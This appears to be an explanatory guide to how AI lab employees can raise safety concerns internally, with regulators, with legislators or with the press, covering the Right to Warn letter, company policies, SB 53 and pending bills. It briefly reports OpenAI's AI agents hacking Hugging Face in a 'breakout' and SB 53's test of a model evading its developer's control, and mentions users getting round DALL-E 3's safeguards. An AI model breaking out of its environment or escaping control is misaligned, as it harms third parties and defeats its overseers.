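# Choosing a disclosure channel for AI lab whistleblowers: internal, regulator, legislature or press

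## Whom can an AI lab employee tell, and what did the Right to Warn letter ask for?

A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. At frontier AI companies, the firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models, that person is an insider: a current or former employee or contractor who knows things the public does not. An insider may learn of a skipped safety review or a weak safeguard before anyone outside does, and then has to decide whom to tell. (What follows is general information and not legal advice.)

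The four main disclosure channels are the company itself, a regulator, a legislature and the press, and OpenAI's recent history has an example of each. Inside the company, staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at frontier AI companies, describes the other three in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally kept staff from warning regulators. That September William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, testified before the US Senate that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. In June 2024 the *New York Times* ran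 a story on OpenAI insiders warning of a "reckless" race for dominance. Taking a concern to a new recipient after an earlier one has failed to act is called escalation.

Lawyers and support organisations fall outside the four channels, and neither has power over the AI system in question. A lawyer can give privileged advice, which means the consultation is confidential and generally cannot be forced into evidence. One support organisation, AIWI (formerly OAISIS), says in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that it started in 2024, is led by two former tech entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, and operates under a German whistleblower charity.

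Outside evaluators, independent organisations that test or review a company's AI systems, are an awkward case because companies invite them in, so talking to them can be part of an insider's job. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI gave two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. The three deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs authorised, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to such groups and doubts that one should.

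### Why the choice is harder in AI

A researcher who thinks a company's tests are too weak to rule out losing control of a model may not be able to point to a broken law, as an accountant who finds falsified books can. Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar point in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* He said that even a statute written around public health might cover some catastrophic risks but miss others, such as the risk from AI systems that are very good at persuasion.

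An insider's evidence, such as test results, details of a model's abilities and internal messages, is usually confidential, and a warning without it is easy to dismiss. OpenAI's current whistleblowing policy (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", among the kinds of misconduct to report, so colleagues are expected to report an insider who takes documents to a journalist.

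Employees can also lose far more than a salary through retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, harassment or other harm done to someone for speaking up. Much of the pay at these companies is equity, which may not turn into cash for years. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer noted that those who lose their jobs could also lose large future payouts.

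### Kokotajlo's refusal

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, or signed it and broke its terms. The agreement was a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. It also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders knew so little about it.

Daniel Kokotajlo had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, focusing on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 after concluding that the company was putting speed ahead of safety, and he did not sign the exit agreement. In a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, he said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He could criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement from his first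 day still applied, so he could not freely disclose what he had learned there.

On 17 May, Kelsey Piper described the exit papers in *Vox*. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the clawback terms, but *Vox* then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. Within about a week, OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and to release former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection and credit the media coverage for the change, a view the timing supports.

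Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the *Vox* story and represented, without charge, the group that formed around him. Little else is public about how the group came together, though an Associated Press report named Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, as co-organisers.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

Thirteen people signed the open letter that followed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he still worked there when AIWI wrote its case study. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

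The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements leave them free to complain only to the companies that may be failing to act. Ordinary whistleblower protection is little help because it centres on illegal conduct. They therefore call on companies to accept four principles:

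1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that bar risk-related criticism, nor punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
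4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The signatories concede at the end of the fourth principle that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that insiders should "initially" use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they say, staff should keep their freedom to take their concerns to the public.

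The letter makes the order of escalation depend on the quality of the first step, so it sets no general rule of "internal first" or "press first". The process used for that step has to be anonymous and has to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. A hotline that reports only to a manager would not qualify. The word "initially" also leaves room to escalate later if a good process produces nothing.

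The signatories do not say who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company and a worried employee will often disagree about that. They also protect trade secrets in the third principle while defending the release of confidential information in the fourth, and give no rule for cases where the proof of a danger is itself a trade secret. According to Transformer, executives fear giving staff carte blanche to release such secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and the letter only partly addresses that fear. Because the principles are only requests, an insider who goes public over a poor internal process can draw an ethical argument from the letter, but no legal defence.

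### What the companies did

OpenAI had made many of its concessions on non-disparagement before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause them. A spokesperson responded to the letter by pointing to the company's hotline, the Integrity Line, and a new board safety committee. Google did not respond to press requests for comment. At the end of July, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. Senator Warren's office (2024) then asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had been disciplined after making one.

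Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, that people who had signed were free to say they had, and that it would not enforce the old agreements. These steps were voluntary and do not prevent another company from using agreements like OpenAI's.

OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing rules, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024 and expanded them from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Under the new version, AI safety concerns are a separate category, and staff may go to regulators or Congress without notifying the company. The policy still falls short of the letter's standard. The Compliance team receives anonymous reports and decides whether to pass them to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. Staff may contact a regulator, but separately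 and on their own initiative, and no independent organisation is involved in the process. OpenAI also says its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". OpenAI therefore still doesn't meet the signatories' condition for requiring staff to raise concerns internally first.

Anthropic published a partial whistleblowing policy in December 2025, as AIWI explained in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook for managing dangerous capabilities. Reports go to the executive in charge of that rulebook, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. The process does not seem to cover complaints that the rulebook itself is too weak. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, which no other frontier company had done publicly.

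### Which policies are public, and are they any good?

AIWI started its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, and more than 35 organisations and experts have signed. The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, distinguishes between disclosing only that a policy exists (Level 0), publishing the policy (Level 1), and publishing results, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them (Level 2). Warren's office had asked OpenAI for similar information. As of December 2025, no AI company had reached Level 2.

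One practical argument for Level 1 is that employees can read a public document without anyone noticing. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider said of their company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. One company, which Koch declined to name, responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

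AIWI rates only whether companies publish their whistleblowing policies, not how good the policies are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has scored their quality. The averages below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which marks individual items out of ten. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the latest information on whether the Chinese companies have published their policies.

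| Company | Whistleblowing policy public? | Latest check | Quality average, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in full | AIWI, January 2026 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | In part | AIWI, January 2026 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | AIWI, January 2026 | 4.9 (Google) |
| Meta | No | AIWI, January 2026 | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | AIWI, January 2026 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | No, or only fragments | AIWI, December 2025 | not scored |
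| Alibaba Cloud | No; urged to establish and publicise one | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No; urged to establish and publicise one | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No; urged to establish and publicise one | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | 0.0 |

All of these checks date from June 2026 or earlier, so a policy released since then would be missing. The scores also predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's longer text.

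Google, with no public policy, scored slightly higher than OpenAI, which had published everything. OpenAI got full marks for making its policy easy to find but 3 out of 10 for the range of people it protected, where Anthropic and Google got 10. Differences of a tenth of a point mean little, and all three leaders scored below half marks. Google's score also seems inconsistent with a Dutch evaluation, cited by AIWI, that ranked its whistleblowing system among the bottom three of more than 70 companies. Because Google's policy isn't public, outsiders have little way to tell which assessment is more accurate.

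AIWI was able to review OpenAI's document and judged that the January 2026 revision had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no binding language that makes the promise of non-retaliation enforceable beyond what statutes already require, no way to appeal, and no clear explanation of how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives.

A decent written policy can mean little if the company acts against it. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy-quality scores reasonable but said Meta had undermined them by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

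## Which channels does the law protect?

In the US, legal protection depends on who receives a report and what it is about. No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, so AI company staff rely on state law and on federal statutes written for particular subjects, such as securities fraud. In California, where most frontier AI companies are based, an employee who reports lawbreaking to the company or to a government agency is fairly well protected. The law protects only some of the employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law, and it gives almost no protection to those who go to the press.

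A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Most whistleblower protection laws apply a reasonable belief test. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's guide for legislators, describes the test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same in the same circumstances. A researcher who reports that a test was skipped can therefore remain protected even if another team had run it, as long as the evidence at the time supported the belief.

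### Reports inside the company

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. The law protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report it to someone with authority over them, to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, or directly to a government agency.

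The main gap in section 1102.5 is that it does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a model that provides very effective help in making bioweapons if the user makes a little effort to get round its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter had already complained of the same gap.

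SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, closes part of this gap. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework therefore breaks state law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, and any employee can report the breach under section 1102.5. Materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to report serious incidents to the state on time also break the law, and employees can report them under the same section.

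In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Newer models have probably added companies to that list, but an insider at another company still has to check whether it meets both thresholds.

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That person needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The definition, set out in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.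 The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This test is hard to meet. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls short, as might hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large. Sayidali and colleagues think it's unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who warned the government in advance about the breakout in which an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems. Under SB 53 the breakout might count as evading control, but the employee would also have needed grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion-dollar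 loss.

It is also unclear who the law covers. LawAI says the phrase could cover anyone with information-security duties or only the specialists who work on catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. AI companies often use contractors to attack models in search of weaknesses, but the law excludes contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, though it set the casualty threshold at 100 people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

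SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company (text on FindLaw). The company must update the person who reported every month and brief its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Employees can use this process if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

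Safety staff may also lack protection for duty speech, meaning concerns they raise as part of their normal job. Employers can argue that a tester who reported a dangerous result was merely doing their work, and Ganz and Koch warn that state laws do not consistently protect such reports. Section 1102.5 protects them whether or not disclosure is part of the employee's duties. SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision has no similar wording, and whether it protects duty speech is unsettled. Excluding duty speech would make little sense, because the provision covers only people whose job is to deal with these risks.

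New York's protection is broader. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Workers must generally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Illinois has a similar danger standard. A Californian whose employment falls under California law can't rely on either state's law.

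### Reports to a regulator

A California employee who reports a legal violation can go to any government or law enforcement agency. For a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, SB 53 gives covered employees two outside recipients, the state Attorney General and "a federal authority". They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Under SB 53, courts can grant temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. State fines are only $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company. The size of that claim may depend on whether it includes lost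 equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data putting median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. They think courts would probably let employees recover lost equity, but existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly provide for it.

Under these rules, an insider could make a fully protected report to an office that has no power over the model. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

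The SEC has clearer powers, but only over securities law. An AI safety problem might fall under that law if, for example, a company raised money by telling investors that it had run safety tests it had skipped. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay to whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, but only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision did not cover him. Other laws may still protect people who report only internally.

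Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC applies the rule to private companies too. In 2023, for example, it fined Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

The 2024 complaint about OpenAI relied on this rule. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements failed to exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC, required workers to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them forfeit whistleblower compensation. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. No SEC decision on the complaint is publicly known, but the agency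 usually keeps investigations confidential, so the lack of a public decision is weak evidence about the complaint's merits.

### Can an insider hand over trade secrets?

Evidence of a dangerous capability may be a trade secret, and wrongly disclosing one can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosing trade secrets in court filings made under seal.

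The immunity helps an employee who sends the Attorney General evidence that the company broke its published framework. It doesn't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, even if SB 53 protects the warning. A company that sued over such a warning might be retaliating under SB 53, but it's unsettled how a court would reconcile the two laws. The immunity also applies only to liability under trade-secret law, so it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to obtain the evidence. Disclosure to a journalist falls outside the immunity because a journalist is neither a government official nor a lawyer.

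### Reports to Congress

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects reports to any member or committee of Congress, a federal agency or a supervisor. The report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of another federal law on shareholder fraud. A pure safety warning doesn't qualify, although evidence that the company misled shareholders about safety might. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

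Section 806 mainly covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, and subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies. An employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI should check whether the company or a parent has SEC reporting duties when the report is made, because a stock market listing or a merger can change the answer. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended section 806 to employees of a listed company's private contractors, but it is unsettled how far that helps staff at an AI company that sells services to a listed firm.

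California law is less explicit about Congress. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to, or testify before, a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. That seems to include a congressional committee's inquiry, but protection for a private message to a single senator is less certain. SB 53 doesn't make clear whether "a federal authority" includes Congress.

Federal contracting law may also protect some insiders. 41 U.S.C. 4712 protects employees of federal contractors who report certain wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a member of Congress. It is debatable whether this covers a danger unrelated to the government contract. congress.wiki's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* describes a bill to widen these protections. The bill was on the House calendar for 30 November 2026,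 according to Newsroom America.

### Reports to the press

The leading case for California is *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. Boeing dismissed two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, after they gave a Seattle newspaper information about problems in the company's auditing. They argued that a press report could alert Congress or regulators to the information. The court held that section 806 protects reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the media.

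The recipient lists in section 1102.5 and SB 53 also leave out journalists. An employee could still argue that a dismissal broke a common-law rule against firing people for reasons contrary to public policy. But LawAI cautions that even with a lawyer's help, it is often hard to predict whether a court will agree.

Ganz and Koch don't ask legislators to change this. They acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave danger or persistently ignored wrongdoing, but say such protection is "unprecedented in the US, so we would not recommend it". "Unprecedented" is too strong for government workers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. AI company staff can't use the federal employee statute that protected him, so the guide's advice may still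 be realistic about what a new AI law could achieve.

### What would the bills in Congress change?

The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report inside the company, to a regulator or law enforcement agency, or to Congress, but it would not protect disclosures to the press. The protection would cover reports of a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

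The bill would help Californians most when they warn about dangers that break no law. Any employee could report one to any of the three recipients, without having to predict 50 casualties. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first, and an employee who won a case would get reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it doesn't settle whether that includes handing over trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law. A company could argue that it doesn't, because the trade-secret immunity applies only to suspected violations of law.

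S.1792 was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and there is no sign that it has moved since. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. The amendment would affect each channel in much the same way as S.1792. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding contractors, but S.1792 already included them. Industry groups were still lobbying over the defence bill's contents on 2 November, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. It is uncertain whether the final bill will include the whistleblower language. Either proposal will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

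A third proposal, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would protect the same three channels and also leave out the press. It defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, but it would also protect disclosures described in the whistleblower statute for federal employees, including those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That cross-reference could cover dangers that break no law, although the official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law.

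The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not general laws, so section 1102.5 would still apply while SB 53's special protection might not. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 as part of the same legislative effort, has no whistleblower section, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). It too would override parts of SB 53, but would make compliance with a published framework a federal duty for large developers, so a Californian could still report a breach under section 1102.5. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending.

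### How do the EU and UK differ?

The EU Whistleblower Directive lets a worker go directly to a competent authority without reporting internally first. It also protects public disclosure, including to the press, if the worker has already reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time. The same protection applies if the worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the problem, or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and generally give feedback within three months.

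The directive covers breaches of specified EU laws. From August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Some dangers that break no law in California may be breaches in the EU, because the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees those models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Ganz and Koch call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. A California employee can use it, but the directive probably would not protect them from a US employer.

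The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which matters to Google DeepMind's London staff, sets stricter conditions as a disclosure moves from the employer to a regulator or Parliament, and then to the press. It covers dangers to health or safety as well as lawbreaking, so long as the worker reasonably believes that disclosure is in the public interest. A report to an official regulator on the government's list, or to a member of Parliament, also requires a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true. To go to the press, the worker must normally have raised the matter with the employer or regulator already, or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. They must also act reasonably and not for personal gain. The rules are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

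### Two concerns, four channels

The table applies current law to a California employee of a large frontier developer who has reasonable cause for the concern.

| Channel | Skipped safety test that breaches the published framework | Grave risk that breaches no law |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Protected for any employee under section 1102.5 | Protected for covered employees if the risk meets SB 53's threshold. **Unsettled:** who is covered |
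| Regulator | Protected for any employee; trade-secret immunity is available for confidential reports | Protected for covered employees who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, above the same threshold. **Unsettled:** use of trade secrets as evidence |
| Legislature | Probably protected in a formal inquiry or hearing. **Unsettled:** a private tip to one member. Sarbanes-Oxley may apply if the company is covered and the facts suggest fraud | **Unsettled:** whether "a federal authority" includes Congress, and how far federal contractor law applies. Otherwise little protection |
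| Press | No clear statutory protection | No clear statutory protection |

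## What happened to insiders who used each channel?

In well-known cases, whistleblowers usually end up reporting outside their organisation, and most suffer retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and spanning 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it.

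Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation; the figure is a range because the facts of some cases are unclear. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who both leaked US government secrets, later lost it. Two cases involving government secrets are weak evidence about how likely a company employee who talks to a reporter is to stay anonymous.

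### Why can't famous cases show which channel works best?

The sample includes only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Suppose 100 engineers each report a problem to their managers, who quietly fix 90 of the problems. If the other ten engineers go to a newspaper and become famous, a list of famous cases will show internal reporting failing every time. It will also leave out anyone who went to a newspaper and got no response. The 83% figure has a similar problem, because people who get what they want from their employer have no reason to go further.

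Two older studies avoid some of this bias. *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (2019), by Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips, used 868 cases from a British advice line, most of which never made the news. People typically raised a concern two or three times inside the organisation before going outside, if they ever did, and tended to pick a more independent recipient each time. Famous whistleblowers may therefore go outside sooner than ordinary ones.

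In *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (1998), Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus studied 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had reported outside the organisation were more likely to change its practices than those who had reported internally, but they suffered more extensive retaliation. They also tended to have stronger evidence, which might explain their success better than the channel does. Because everyone in the study had been fired, it can't show whether reporting externally makes dismissal more likely.

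In the SEC's annual reports from the late 2010s, roughly 80% of the whistleblower award recipients who had worked at the company they reported had first raised the problem internally, or knew that their supervisors were already aware of it. So trying the company first doesn't rule out a successful report to a regulator later. But awards are rare, and they go only to people whose tips led to substantial penalties. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. The ratio of awards to tips understates a serious tipster's chances, because two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips and awards often come years after the tip.

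None of these studies covers AI companies.

### Four insiders at technology companies

AIWI has published case studies of six named whistleblowers from technology companies, including Kokotajlo and Timnit Gebru. Google pushed Gebru out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. The table covers the other four and relies mainly on AIWI for what happened to them.

| Insider | Order of channels | Personal outcome |
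|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | SEC, Congress and press at about the same time | Had left before going public; later founded a nonprofit |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla (Norway), from 2021 | Company, then regulators and press | Surveillance and sanctions at work; won two legal cases and about £10,000; unemployed as of March 2026 |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Company, then senators, then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and press | Still at Microsoft as of March 2026 |
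| Jack Poulson, Google, 2018 | Company for about a month, then resignation and publicity | Gave up his job; later founded a nonprofit |

AIWI says in its newsletter that the six whistleblowers tried internal channels first and that every case led to some change at the company. But its case page lists Haugen's and Kokotajlo's cases as external only, which leaves four that began internally. AIWI also counts "increased public or regulatory scrutiny" as an impact on the company, and almost any whistleblower who makes the news would bring that about. It invited the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies but did not contact the companies.

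Some of AIWI's larger claims are also doubtful, including that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. Haugen was a Facebook product manager who copied thousands of internal documents, including research on the harm Instagram did to some teenagers. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September 2021, and she testified to the Senate in October. The European Commission had already proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published its draft bill in May 2021. So she didn't prompt either law, though she may well have influenced the final text of the British one, because she gave evidence to the parliamentary committee examining the draft.

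Facebook reacted sooner, pausing its plans for a children's version of Instagram two weeks after the *Journal* started publishing and before Haugen had revealed her name. This suggests that the press coverage prompted the pause. No SEC penalty resulting from her complaints is publicly known.

Krupski gave Tesla data to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which published its findings in May 2023, and also reported safety concerns to regulators. AIWI says his reports contributed to that December's recall of two million vehicles for a software update to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The US road-safety regulator had opened the investigation behind the recall in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Krupski's information may have helped, but the regulator already had a strong reason to act. He fared worst of the four, and winning in court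 didn't get him another job.

Jones's case has the clearest sequence. In December 2023 he found that users could get round the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He reported it to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn, but took it down after, he says, Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to senators in January 2024, and in March he sent and published letters to the FTC (the US consumer-protection agency) and Microsoft's board. CNBC covered the letters, and within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that had produced violent and sexual images, but kept the product on the market. Jones got more from a week of publicity than from three months of internal reports, though the FTC letter arrived at the same time and may have added to the pressure.

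Poulson went public about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. AIWI says his resignation contributed to the end of the project. An anonymous source had exposed Dragonfly to *The Intercept* about a month before he left. Some 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, members of Congress objected, and the company's own privacy staff clashed with the project team. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project. Poulson probably helped by adding his name and expertise to a story that began with the leak.

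The press played a part in all four cases, which fits the pattern in Kokotajlo's case. But AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and an insider whose story no journalist wanted would probably not appear among them.

More recently, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before warning publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. US lawmakers were calling for new AI rules by 10 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was considering a package of AI safeguards. Coxon's warning got him a hearing within a month, but passing a law is much harder than getting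 legislators' attention.

### What happened after anonymous reports to the press?

Anonymous reports to journalists are now more common than named ones. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 cases related to AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026. In its list, seven cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, but AIWI's summary gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI.

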